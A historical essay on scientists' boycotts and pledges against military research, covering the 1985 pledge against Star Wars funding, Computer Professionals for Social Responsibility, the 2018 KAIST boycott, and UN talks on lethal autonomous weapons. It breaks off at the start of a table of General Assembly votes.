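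Late in 1985, computer scientists at Berkeley pledged in their own *Statement on Star Wars* (Thompson, Lawler and colleagues, 1985) not to apply for or accept money from SDIO. They wrote that a defence reliable enough to protect the population was not feasible in the foreseeable future, and that a more limited one would encourage both sides to build more weapons. Only eight people signed, but they included Richard Karp and Manuel Blum, two leading theorists of what computers can do efficiently. The Eastport group, which told SDIO that the software was feasible, had a member from Berkeley, so SDIO could still get advice from the university while several of its best-known computer scientists refused to help.

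### Who signed and who did not

The pledge spread quickly when the universities reopened in the autumn. By the end of September, 53 of the 73 physicists at Illinois had signed. The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* (1985) reports that 42 of 56 faculty and senior researchers in physics at Princeton had signed by early October, along with 25 of 42 mathematicians. The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985), an editorial supporting the pledge, counted more than 40 campuses that month, but only a third of Harvard's physicists had signed.

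By 13 May 1986 the organisers had signatures from 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Science for the People counted just over 7,000 American signers around the end of 1987, so more than nine-tenths of them had joined in the first year. It also reported about 5,000 signers abroad, most of them in Japan.

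Engineers were less willing to sign, and more of them stood to lose funding. Physics Today reported in November 1985 that the head of electrical engineering at Cornell, where the pledge began, estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of his faculty were interested in SDI contracts. J. R. Shealy, a Cornell engineer, took SDI money. Charles explains in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that Shealy saw SDI simply as a way to pay for his research on growing semiconductor crystals.

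The number of signatures is also a poor measure of what physicists in general thought of the research. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid a polling company to telephone 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Respondents opposed deploying a missile defence by 62 percent to 23 but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77 percent to 21. Many physicists evidently wanted the government to study missile defence without building it, but signing the pledge meant staying out of the studies as well.

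### A letter from the laboratories and a rival committee

Scientists at government and industrial laboratories could not easily join a boycott, because they had little control over where their funding came from. Some would have had to resign to keep a promise not to work on SDI. In March 1986, 14 prominent scientists circulated a letter to Congress that laboratory scientists could sign. The 14 included John Backus of IBM, who had invented the programming language Fortran, and J. Carson Mark, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory.

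In the final letter, dated 19 June, Anderson, Backus and colleagues (1986) wrote that officials had given the "erroneous impression" of almost unanimous support among scientists. They doubted that the country could afford to divert so many skilled people to SDI, and they asked Congress to limit it "to a scale appropriate to exploratory research". According to The Christian Science Monitor's *‘Star wars’ under the gun*, more than 1,600 laboratory scientists had signed by then, many of whom worked on SDI. The total later passed 2,100.

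This request was more moderate than the pledge and closer to what physicists had told the pollsters. It was also harder for SDIO to dismiss, because officials had suggested that the program's opponents were outside the scientific mainstream, and they could hardly say that about their own researchers. Senators Daniel Evans and Bennett Johnston told their colleagues that the laboratory scientists would have found it far easier "to sign nothing, to say nothing".

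In the autumn of 1985, people on both sides doubted that anyone would organise a petition in favour of SDI. Kogut thought few physicists would defend the idea of a missile shield in public, even if they wanted the contracts. But by the following May, supporters had formed the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World, with Frederick Seitz of Rockefeller University as acting chairman. Its signers included the physicists John Wheeler and Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos. They told a Senate subcommittee that it was "unscientific and unwise" to oppose SDI so early in the research.

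The committee grew from about 90 members in May to about 100 in October. A spokesman told The Christian Science Monitor that most scientists were "either pro or neutral" (*Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'*). The telephone poll contradicts him about physicists, unless he meant support for the research alone.

### Did the pledge threaten academic freedom?

Some of the pledge's critics disliked SDI too. Roger Newton, a physicist at Indiana University, agreed that the program was ill conceived and a waste of money. But he thought the government had a duty to support some missile defence research, and that it was wrong to press colleagues to stay away from it. He also thought many signers were being hypocritical, because their fields were so remote from missile defence that they would never have applied for the money.

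Weissman and Kogut replied that they, at least, were eligible for SDI money. Kogut was looking for money to build a compact supercomputer, and Weissman had advised the aerospace company Rockwell on infrared detectors. They conceded that most signers were unlikely to receive any soon. But senior signers risked annoying the agencies that paid for their other research, and junior ones had "drastically limited their options in the job market".

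Jack Ruina, an MIT professor who had directed ARPA in the early 1960s, made a broader objection in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, although he described himself as deeply concerned about SDI's goals. He argued that peer review, which a discipline needs to separate good research from bad, depends on academics judging each other's work on its scientific merit. If they also start judging whether a colleague's research serves a just cause, someone with an unpopular opinion may have reason to fear for a grant or a promotion. Ruina thought informal pressure was enough to do this damage, even if no university adopted a political position.

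Siekevitz, in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*, answered that Congress and the administration had brought politics into the laboratory by deciding to pay for missile defence. He argued that scientists were free to resist that pressure and to tell others they were doing so. He agreed with Ruina that organised resistance harmed academic life, but thought the harm was trivial compared with a nuclear arms race that might end in "the obliteration of universities".

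Siekevitz's first point is stronger than his second. The second, that the stakes justify pressure on colleagues, will convince only people who already think SDI is dangerous, and a supporter of SDI could use it to demand that everyone join in. But Ruina's objection applies to pressure, and asking a colleague to sign a petition need not involve any. Whether it does depends on who is asking, since a professor has a great deal of power over his own student and a graduate student has none over a professor.

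The campaign's opponents applied pressure too. In 1985 Colonel Paul Theuer, who ran an Army engineering laboratory at the University of Illinois, ordered it to stop working with people who had publicly opposed SDI. Science for the People reports that the pledge's success on campus prompted the order, and that he withdrew it after heavy criticism. Some of the campaign's organisers at Cornell originally wanted to ban SDI research from the campus but dropped the idea, according to the university's vice-president for research. At Tufts University a large majority of the faculty voted for a ban in October 1985, but the vote was not binding and the administration ignored it.

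### Did SDIO run short of contractors?

An SDIO spokesman said in October 1987 that the boycott had "absolutely no impact" on the research. He had an interest in saying so, but the available figures support him. GAO found that the university office's budget rose from $28 million in fiscal 1985 to a planned $111 million in 1986. Some of that was for small businesses and medical uses of lasers, but the part for innovative research alone was due to triple, to about $76 million.

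Robert Krinsky, writing in Science for the People, reports a similar increase in total SDI funding for universities, from $24 million in 1985 to $133 million in 1986, in 1982 dollars. His 1986 figure is larger than the university office's whole budget, so he may have counted contracts from other parts of SDI. He also reports that the funding fell to $101 million in 1987, when the program as a whole was still growing. A shortage of willing professors could have caused the fall, but so could many other things, and Krinsky does not suggest that SDIO had grants it could not give away.

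Universities were also a small part of SDI. GAO identified 66 contracts with educational institutions in fiscal 1985, worth $18.6 million. That was 1.9 percent of the money SDIO could classify by type of contractor, while American businesses received 83 percent. The records were incomplete, but the gap is so large that better records would hardly change the conclusion. If every university had refused to take part, SDIO could still have spent nearly all of its budget.

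Even within universities, the Pentagon had more good applicants than it could fund. It had started a separate program, the University Research Initiative, in 1986, and its report *The Merit Review Process for Competitive Selection of University Research Projects* (1987) gives the results of the first competition. Universities submitted 816 proposals. Reviewers rated 165 outstanding, and the Pentagon had enough money for 86. Defense Department officials told Congress in *The University Role in Defense Research and Development* (1987) that there was "an abundance of unfunded proposals".

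These numbers show how replaceability works. Suppose that SDI had been choosing among the same 165 outstanding groups for the same 86 contracts, and that a fraction *r* of the groups refused to take part. The number left would be 165 × (1 − *r*), and SDIO could fill every contract as long as this was at least 86:

165 × (1 − *r*) ≥ 86, which gives *r* ≤ 0.48

| Share of groups refusing | Groups left | Contracts filled, out of 86 |
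|---|---|---|
| 0% | 165 | 86 |
| 25% | 124 | 86 |
| 45% | 91 | 86 |
| 60% | 66 | 66 |
| 80% | 33 | 33 |

The first 79 refusals leave no contract unfilled. Each refusal after that leaves one more unfilled, unless the program accepts some of the 651 proposals that reviewers ranked lower. If it does, the work still gets done, though perhaps not as well.

Parnas, who had by then resigned from SDIO's panel, argued that if everyone who knew the shield would be untrustworthy refused to work on it, "there will be no program". He added that "every individual's decision makes a difference". The first claim is plausible if the people who know this are also the only ones who can do the work. The second is doubtful as far as staffing goes, because the program can usually replace one person who refuses. A single refusal affects staffing if the program is already close to having too few people, or if it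 persuades many others to refuse.

The pledge may have crossed such a threshold in one narrow group. By late 1986, nearly 60 percent of the combined faculties of 20 leading physics departments had signed. But SDIO could turn to other departments, engineers and companies. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to SDIO's director, said that very little of the program was basic research and that only a small percentage of engineers had signed.

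The program may have had to settle for weaker researchers. Ionson said his orders were to get "the most brilliant minds in our country", but many of them had refused. He later remarked that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one". That is a strange claim about an office meant to find new ideas, though it may be true of routine measurement. Nobody has measured whether the quality of the research suffered, or by how much.

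### When the program wants the name

A program can replace a skilled researcher more easily than a famous one whose endorsement would help promote it. If SDIO wanted to tell Congress that the physicists at Princeton supported it, recruiting physicists elsewhere would not help. The pledge was strongest when SDIO wanted such endorsements, and Ionson had made it stronger by saying openly that he wanted the universities' prestige. When he left the job, he called the suggestion that his office had been founded partly to win support on campuses "absolute garbage", but his remarks of March 1985 make this denial hard to believe.

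In the autumn of 1985, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, the director of SDIO, said that only "a few diehards" opposed the program. A year later he admitted that his opponents' signature campaign was "having a lot of impact", because many of the signers were people he "would like very much to have in favor" of the program. He regretted losing their support but did not complain that he lacked their labour.

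The effect on Congress is harder to establish. Senator Johnston, who led attempts to cut SDI's budget, said he knew of no recent program that had provoked so much concern from scientists. Congressional aides told Science for the People that the boycott, the laboratories' letter and the critical studies had all helped, but that they could not separate the boycott's effect from the rest. The magazine was sympathetic to the boycott, and Johnston already opposed SDI. Even before anyone signed the pledge, Congress had given the program less than the Pentagon requested.

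An ordinary petition might have had much the same influence, since it would also have told Congress what the signers thought. A pledge can be more convincing because people who give up money for an opinion probably hold it sincerely. Newton's complaint therefore matters to the pledge's effectiveness as well as its honesty, because a promise from someone who would never have applied for the money is no more convincing than a signature on a petition. The signatures of graduate students who needed jobs were better evidence of conviction, although SDIO cared more about the Nobel laureates.

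Organisations can withhold their names too. In a ballot of American Mathematical Society members, 57 percent supported a resolution that the society would "lend no support to the Star Wars program". Shulman reports in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* that about 7,000 members voted, nearly twice as many as usually voted for the society's officers. The resolution barred the society's representatives from seeking SDI money but left individual mathematicians free to do so, so it avoids some of Ruina's objection.

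A refusal can also stop the work itself if almost no one else can do it. Supporters of the pledge often cited West Germany, where 18 leading nuclear scientists, including Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, declared in 1957 that they would not take part in making nuclear weapons. Science for the People credits them with having "completely killed the program". The scientists were hard to replace, but West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 not to build such weapons. In 1958, its parliament still voted to equip the army with missiles that could carry American warheads.

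### The boycott of KAIST

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a research centre for military AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. In early April more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott of the whole university, organised by Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales in Australia. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without "meaningful human control", the campaigners' term for keeping people in charge of decisions to attack.

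KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, responded within a day. He said the university had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons and promised it would do no research "counter to human dignity", including work on autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control. Walsh and the others called off the boycott within a week.

Few protesting researchers have got what they asked for so quickly, but the boycotters had asked for very little. The centre stayed open and Hanwha remained its partner. The centre could continue all its announced projects, which included AI for command decisions, navigation for large unmanned submarines, and software to recognise and track objects. Some of these would be useful in an autonomous weapon. Shin also said KAIST had never planned to build such weapons. If that was true, the boycott produced a public commitment but changed no research.

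The threat of a boycott worked because KAIST, like any university that wants an international reputation, could not easily do without the field's best-known researchers. The boycotters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks. SDIO had wanted prestige from universities but could manage without it. Hanwha was in an even stronger position, since it did not depend on the boycotters' goodwill and could give any forbidden project to its own engineers.

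### The pledge of July 2018

Three months later, at an AI conference in Stockholm, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. About 2,400 individuals and 160 organisations had signed it, promising to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. The signers included Google's AI company DeepMind, its three founders (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman) and Elon Musk.

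The 2018 pledge is much harder to check than the 1985 one. Anyone could find out whether a professor had taken money from SDIO, the sponsor named in the 1985 pledge. The 2018 pledge covers a type of weapon that governments still have not agreed how to define, and it has no procedure for deciding whether a signer has broken it. A company can sell the armed forces software for recognising objects or coordinating drones and still maintain that it has not helped to build an autonomous weapon.

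Some prominent signers have moved closer to military work since then. In February 2025 Hassabis and another executive announced revised principles for Google, which dropped an earlier promise not to develop AI for weapons. That July, Musk's AI company, xAI, won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that xAI and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, were competing in a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Neither Google's new principles nor xAI's 2025 contract necessarily breaks the pledge. The drone contest is harder to reconcile with it, though such a swarm would not necessarily choose its own targets.

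Other signers, including Walsh, have continued to campaign for a treaty. The pledge called for one because its organisers did not expect voluntary promises to be enough. Armed forces that want autonomous weapons can buy from companies that never signed, such as Anduril, an American firm founded in 2017 to sell autonomous systems to the military.

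## How did the computing profession's own peace organisation rise, and why did it leave weapons behind?

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) asked more of people than the pledges of 1985 and 2018, which they could sign without joining anything. Its members paid dues, ran local chapters, read military planning documents and gave talks about them. The organisation lasted from 1981 to 2013, but military computing was its main subject only until the end of the Cold War.

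### From an office email to a national organisation

CPSR began with a message Severo Ornstein sent to colleagues at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory in October 1981. Ornstein had come from Bolt Beranek and Newman, which built the first switching computers for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2016), he said he had left because the work there was becoming more and more military. At Xerox, researchers could do advanced work without asking DARPA for money.

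Ornstein wrote in his memoir, *Computing in the Middle Ages* (2002), that after Reagan's election he "began to fear for [his] life". He sent the email in response to a series of statements by Alexander Haig, the Secretary of State, that he thought irresponsible. His colleagues never discussed politics at work, and some told him it was not his place to start. Others replied that the country had to be strong. Those who shared his fear of nuclear war began to meet, and researchers and students from Stanford joined them. They chose a name for the group in the summer of 1982. Early the next year they registered it as a non-profit organisation, opened an office in Palo Alto and started a newsletter. Ornstein and his wife, Laura Gould, had hoped to retire to Europe, but they stayed because nobody else could keep CPSR running.

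Their managers at Xerox neither supported this activity nor threatened anyone over it. Finn and DuPont report that some members elsewhere missed out on opportunities because the Pentagon paid for so much computer science, and that a major computing conference refused CPSR a booth in 1983.

The founders modelled CPSR on Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group of doctors who had campaigned against nuclear war since the 1960s. The doctors had shown that people could take a moral position and still speak as professionals. CPSR also copied their system of local chapters. Its chapters chose their own projects, while the Palo Alto group set the national agenda. Ornstein later thought the chapter system "may've been a mistake". There are doctors in every town, but computer researchers were concentrated around Palo Alto and Boston, and small chapters elsewhere had trouble staying together.

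CPSR's guidelines limited it to education and ruled out lobbying for particular bills. American tax law allows charities a modest amount of lobbying, so the founders were stricter than they had to be.

### Why the technical argument won

Suchman often led CPSR's debate about whether to call such weapons wrong. Brian Smith, the group's first president, wanted members to concentrate on what computers could not do. The members partly compromised. In the general statement that Smith circulated in 1982, they said they deplored the use of "our knowledge and skills" for weapons that added more to "our common peril" than to security. But when they addressed the public, they talked about errors. An advertisement for the San Jose Mercury News warned that computer failure or human error "could accidentally trigger a nuclear war".

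The technical argument drew on what CPSR's members knew and set the organisation apart from the many groups that already called nuclear weapons immoral. It also fitted the rule about education and was easier to make in an office where colleagues objected to politics. Above all, people of any party could accept it. Members rarely discussed party politics, and CPSR could work with allies such as Parnas, who did not share all its objections to military computing. It sold copies of his essays on missile-defence software through its newsletter.

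This approach brought CPSR attention. In 1984 the trade magazine Computing called it the most interesting and fastest growing organisation of its kind. Volunteers toured the country with a slide show about the risks of using computers in war, and by 1987 CPSR had a training packet for its speakers. Finn and DuPont think its members were credible partly because they were criticising a technology their own careers depended on.

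Not everyone accepted their idea of responsibility. John McCarthy, who had accused SDI's critics of speaking beyond their competence, drafted a proposal for a rival organisation under the same name, *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility* (1984). He thought the profession's duty was to find ways for computers to improve society. For example, he suggested replacing forgeable paper credentials with databases that recorded people's eye colour and perhaps their fingerprints.

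The technical argument also had a weakness that became apparent only later. People who agreed that missile-defence software would be untrustworthy did not have to agree about anything else, such as whether governments or companies posed the greater danger. They also had not decided what to say about a weapon that worked. These gaps hardly mattered while they all feared nuclear war.

### Growth and new subjects

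CPSR drew complaints that it was losing its focus almost from the start. In the summer of 1983 Peter Hubbard, a member in San Jose, wrote to the newsletter that the group seemed to be moving away from "the nuclear issue", and asked the editors to say what its focus was. The chapters were free to follow their members' broad interests. One group studied computers in the workplace, and others promoted participatory design, a Scandinavian practice in which the people who will use a system help to design it.

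There are two accounts of why CPSR took up civil liberties in the mid-1980s. According to a 1990 press release, the project began in 1985 in response to Reagan's attempt to restrict access to government computer systems. But Gary Chapman, CPSR's first executive director, wrote in a 1987 email that it had started more or less by accident, because he and Ornstein wanted more variety in the newsletter and people were sending them good articles on the subject. Both accounts may be true, but Chapman was writing privately to colleagues, while the press release was announcing a grant for the project. His version also fits Finn and DuPont's finding that few members cared much about the subject at first.

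CPSR was largest in 1988 and 1989, when it had 21 chapters and 3,100 dues-paying members. That was fewer people than the 3,700 professors who had signed the pledge against SDI money by May 1986.

### The money for weapons work runs out

Ornstein told the Computer History Museum that the fall of the Berlin Wall in November 1989 was what really undid CPSR, because the danger no longer seemed immediate. Membership fell by about a third, to 2,100 in 1991, and then to 1,800 by 1995. The foundations that had supported CPSR in its early years had stopped giving, and its leaders feared they would be unable to pay the staff. Eric Roberts, then the secretary, said that in 1989 CPSR faced its worst financial crisis since its founding. The leaders could not agree on whether to keep focusing on the reliability of military systems, take on many subjects, or close.

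Chapman, a former Special Forces medic, wanted to move government funding of computer research from the Pentagon to civilian agencies such as the National Science Foundation. He left CPSR to work on the 21st Century Project, which aimed to redirect technology policy towards peaceful purposes and had $100,000 from the Rockefeller Foundation. CPSR lost the staff member most committed to the question of military funding and could not afford to replace him immediately.

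In 1990 CPSR gained a new donor, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). Mitch Kapor, who had made a fortune from the Lotus spreadsheet, and John Perry Barlow, a former lyricist for the Grateful Dead, founded the EFF to defend the rights of computer users in response to US Secret Service raids on people suspected of computer crime. Agents had seized equipment from Steve Jackson Games, a Texas games publisher, along with drafts of a role-playing game that they took for a manual for criminals. The publisher has preserved the EFF's announcements of 10 July 1990 in *Formation documents and mission statement for the EFF* (1990). On the day the EFF introduced itself in Washington, it gave CPSR $275,000 over two years, the largest donation in CPSR's history.

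The EFF earmarked all of the money for civil liberties. The money would pay for policy meetings in Washington, papers on computers and civil liberties, and scrutiny of the government's computer-crime investigations. CPSR's announcement claimed "over 20,000 members", a figure that probably has an extra zero.

The effect was visible in CPSR's newsletter within months. The autumn 1990 issue consisted mostly of a long essay by Barlow about hackers and the Secret Service, followed by the EFF's mission statement and a legal overview. It contained almost nothing on CPSR's old subjects. Barlow also gave the main speech at that year's annual meeting.

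### The founders' complaint and the results in Washington

In February 1991 CPSR's leaders exchanged emails about its future before a retreat. Suchman wrote that people described the organisation's course as either "development" or "drift". Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist and former president, complained that most of the civil liberties work "is being produced by lawyers, not computer professionals". He felt that his own knowledge had little to do with it and suggested splitting CPSR in two. Ornstein agreed that CPSR's expertise did not qualify it to comment on most of these questions.

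The founders were applying the rule that had decided the earlier argument with Suchman, that CPSR should speak about what its members knew professionally. They had used that rule to keep moral objections to weapons in the background, and now they wanted to use it to exclude legal arguments about privacy.

Jeff Johnson, a board member, objected instead to the assumption that world events had ended interest in the reliability of military computers. The Gulf War was being fought as he wrote, and the Patriot battery's fatal software error came later that month. The end of the Cold War had removed the fear that brought CPSR its members and grants, but the group's original subject had become more topical.

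The civil liberties project had results to set against the complaint of drift. Its best-known success concerned the National Crime Information Center, a database the FBI runs for police forces across the country. The FBI planned to expand it and add a feature to track the movements of people who had not been charged with any crime. CPSR published a critical report in 1988, and the FBI dropped the feature soon afterwards. Finn and DuPont write that the FBI dropped the whole database, but their note quoting Roberts shows that it gave up only the tracking feature.

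The FBI removed the feature CPSR had attacked and went ahead with the rest of the expansion. This is better evidence of influence than CPSR ever had against Strategic Computing or SDI. Roberts told members that CPSR had received public credit for the decision, but he and the press office had an interest in saying so, and the FBI may also have been responding to other critics. CPSR also said, in a statement preserved by Steve Jackson Games, that a House subcommittee had followed its advice on changes to the computer-crime law.

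But the FBI report came out two years before the EFF's grant, and it did not depend on the kind of legal work Winograd disliked. CPSR had long argued that unreliable records in the database would lead police to the wrong people, which was close to its argument about weapons. The same method may have worked better this time because the target was smaller. The FBI could give up one feature and keep its project, while SDIO could not have satisfied CPSR without abandoning the shield. Ornstein liked to think that CPSR had helped limit SDI, but he thought the program's cost and failed tests had probably been "far more effective than our meager efforts".

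### Did CPSR change its philosophy?

Finn and DuPont see a deeper change behind the new subjects. They call the early CPSR "substantivist", meaning that its members thought technology carries its own values and shapes the society that uses it, so people may have to refuse some of it. They think the later CPSR became "instrumentalist" and treated technology as a tool that good design could turn to good ends. In their account, Silicon Valley's optimism replaced the founders' scepticism, which made it harder for CPSR to resist the computer industry's growing power.

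Some of CPSR's later work fits this description. In 1991 it sponsored a meeting on encryption and privacy with the EFF and RSA Data Security, a company that sold encryption. A statement released that year promised that privacy technology would also make the economy more competitive. When the Clinton administration planned a national information network, CPSR argued that a well-designed one could revitalise communities.

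The description fits the early CPSR less well. Its main argument was that complex software fails in situations its designers did not foresee. A person can believe that and still think of a computer as a neutral tool that nobody should trust with nuclear weapons. The EFF's 1990 grant later changed what CPSR worked on, but it did not stop CPSR from criticising a product associated with its largest donor. In the year of the grant, CPSR publicly criticised Lotus Marketplace, a database of American households and businesses from the company Kapor had founded.

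Finn and DuPont's facts also support a simpler explanation. The threat that had led people to join CPSR disappeared, foundations stopped funding it, and the one large donor available wanted to fund something else. The members had never agreed on a politics that might have given them a reason to refuse the money. If the same $275,000 had been earmarked for studying the reliability of smart weapons, CPSR could probably have continued that work through the 1990s, whatever its members thought about technology in general.

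### What CPSR left behind

The EFF's money had run out by 1994, but the work it paid for outlasted CPSR. In 1991 CPSR held the first Computers, Freedom and Privacy conference, which continued under other organisers until 2015. That year it also obtained a $5,000 grant for the first meeting of Privacy International, now a well-known British charity. In 1994 it helped launch the Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington, under Marc Rotenberg, who had run CPSR's office there. CPSR also introduced participatory design conferences to the United States, which helped spread the practice among American designers.

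CPSR created no comparable successor to continue its work on weapons. Its legacy from that period includes the book *Computers in Battle*, which Chapman edited with David Bellin, and an award for social responsibility, which it first gave to Parnas in 1987. Another professional society now presents the award.

CPSR dissolved in 2013. Doug Schuler, a longtime member, announced this in the Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*. He wrote that the age of participatory membership organisations seemed to be over, and that hundreds of other groups now worked on the problems CPSR had raised. The last Norbert Wiener Award went to Chapman, who had died in 2010. Schuler added that the ethical problems of computerised war had "not gone away", and mentioned cheap drones. A new international coalition had begun its campaign against killer robots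 in spring 2013.

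## How did researchers bring autonomous weapons before the United Nations, and what came of it?

CPSR contributed little to the new coalition, although Lucy Suchman later joined its scientists' group. That group began with Noel Sharkey, a University of Sheffield roboticist known to British television viewers as a judge on *Robot Wars*.

### From a newspaper article to Geneva

In August 2007 Sharkey wrote in the Guardian that armies wanted to give robots the decision to kill, and that the world needed international law on the subject before it was too late. He gave military audiences the same warning. In September 2009, at a meeting in Sheffield, he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who worked on arms control, and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. They wanted governments to discuss a ban on autonomous weapons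 and to keep nuclear weapons off all unmanned vehicles.

ICRAC could explain the technology, but it was far too small to lobby dozens of governments. Human Rights Watch had the experience ICRAC lacked, having helped to lead the campaigns behind the treaties against landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). In October 2012, several organisations met in New York to form the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. On 19 November, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before any army deployed them. The organisations launched the campaign in London in April 2013. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated it, and ICRAC had a seat on its steering committee.

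That spring Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, sent the Human Rights Council a report on "lethal autonomous robotics". He wanted every country to stop developing and using such weapons until governments had agreed on rules for them, which was less than the campaign asked for. In November 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) accepted a French proposal to hold talks, and the first took place in Geneva in May 2014. Sharkey debated Ronald Arkin there, an American roboticist who thought robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

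The subject had gone from a campaign report to a UN meeting in 18 months, which is quick for arms control. Nobody had proposed it to the CCW before the campaigners did, so the meeting is the clearest effect the critics had. But governments conceded little, because they had agreed only to discuss the matter for four days.

### What scientists added to the campaign

The humanitarian organisations knew how to win a treaty, but a government could dismiss the weapons they feared as science fiction. Researchers in the field could contradict that with some authority. In October 2013 ICRAC published a call for a ban signed by more than 270 scientists and engineers from 37 countries.

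The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the 2018 pledge, reached many more people with an open letter released on 28 July 2015 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Buenos Aires. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Toby Walsh, who went on to organise the KAIST boycott, were among those behind it. The letter said autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades", and called for a ban on offensive ones "beyond meaningful human control". More than 1,000 researchers had signed by the day of release. About 4,500 eventually did, along with some 26,000 other people, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

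Newspapers covered the letter enthusiastically, but when CCW members met that November, they agreed only to another week of informal talks, as they had the year before. They moved to formal talks only at the end of 2016, when they created a Group of Governmental Experts. The letter may have made that easier, but it was also a natural step after three rounds of informal talks, and no government has said that the letter changed its position.

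Walsh released a second letter in August 2017, at the next IJCAI conference, in Melbourne. This time the signers were 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries, among them Musk and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. They asked CCW governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers" without specifying how, though many newspapers reported that they had demanded a ban. They had timed the letter for the first day of the new expert group's work, but the UN had cancelled the session because several countries, especially Brazil, had not paid their dues.

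The group finally met in November 2017, and the campaign used the occasion to show *Slaughterbots*, a short film that Russell had made with the Future of Life Institute. In the film, tiny drones carrying explosive charges use face recognition to hunt down politicians and students. At the end, Russell says on screen that the technology already exists. The film had more than two million views within weeks. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, objected in IEEE Spectrum that the film ignored defences as simple as netting and gave no reason why governments would mass-produce such a weapon. Russell and three colleagues published a reply.

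Campaigners counted 19 governments in favour of a ban at the end of 2016 and 26 by April 2018. The letters and the film may have caused the increase, but steady lobbying in Geneva could equally explain it. Few of the countries on the list were likely to build the weapons. China was, but it supported a ban only on their use and remained free to develop them.

Letters to individual governments are easier to link to later decisions. In November 2017 Canadian researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked their prime minister to support a ban. Two years later he instructed his foreign minister to work for one. Belgian scientists published a similar letter in December 2017, and their parliament passed a resolution for a ban the following July. In both countries the scientists were writing to politicians who depended on their votes and, in Canada, had made AI a national priority.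 But neither country could make the United States or Russia accept a ban.

### How one government can stop the talks

The CCW, which dates from 1980, is a short general treaty with separate protocols, each dealing with one kind of weapon, such as mines or incendiary bombs. Countries that join can choose which protocols to accept. Members can add a protocol only by consensus, which means that nobody objects. They apply the same rule to the agenda, the instructions for the expert group and its final report. A government that dislikes where the talks are going therefore has several chances each year to stop them, and it can usually get a sentence weakened just by threatening to object.

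By 2018 most of the governments taking part wanted to negotiate a treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel, among others, opposed it. The expert group instead agreed on a list of guiding principles, and CCW members endorsed the final eleven in November 2019. Under these principles, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. Another principle is that the technology should not be described as if it were human. The principles are not binding and mostly restate duties that armed forces already had.

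At the treaty's review conference in December 2021, the same few countries blocked a mandate to negotiate, and the experts got ten more days of talks. In March 2022, two weeks after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to accept the agenda, so the delegates spent the session talking informally. In 2023, the treaty's members told the experts to draft elements of a possible agreement by 2026, "without prejudging its nature".

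The delegates also failed to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons. For years the British armed forces used "autonomous" only for a machine that could understand a commander's higher intent, and no such machine existed. In 2018 China proposed a definition that included, among other requirements, that nobody could switch the weapon off once it had started. A ban based on either definition would not have covered any weapon that armies were buying.

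### Why blinding lasers were easier to ban

The CCW's members were bound by the same consensus rule in October 1995, when they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, so the rule alone does not explain the failure. Campaigners like this precedent because governments acted before any army had used such a weapon on a large scale.

Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue of blinding lasers in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then brought together eye doctors, laser specialists and lawyers, who established how the weapons would damage the eye and how little doctors could do to treat the injury. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of about ten American laser programs. A Chinese company was already marketing a portable laser that could damage soldiers' eyes from kilometres away. The Pentagon had resisted a ban, but on 1 September it announced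 a policy against lasers designed to blind. Diplomats adopted the protocol six weeks later.

The United States changed its position on blinding lasers first, and consensus on a ban followed. It could accept the ban because it covered very little. Armies kept their lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, even though these can blind people by accident. American officers also had reason to fear blinding lasers, since a cheap Chinese one could blind their pilots.

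Autonomy is a way of operating a missile, a drone or a submarine, and its value to armed forces grows as computers improve. Ships have long carried guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because no sailor could react in time. A general ban would have to exempt these guns or remove them. A violation would also be much harder to prove than one involving the lasers, which caused one recognisable injury, because a person killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as a person killed by a piloted one.

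The ICRC seems to have learned from this. In 2021 it recommended banning only autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and limiting the rest. A ban on targeting people would be closer to the laser protocol because armies could keep their missile defences, though they would still give up more than they did under that protocol.

### Votes in New York and a decision in Geneva

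Governments that were tired of the CCW went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Austria, which had joined the supporters of a ban in 2018, led the effort. The Assembly has adopted these resolutions on autonomous weapons:

| Date | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
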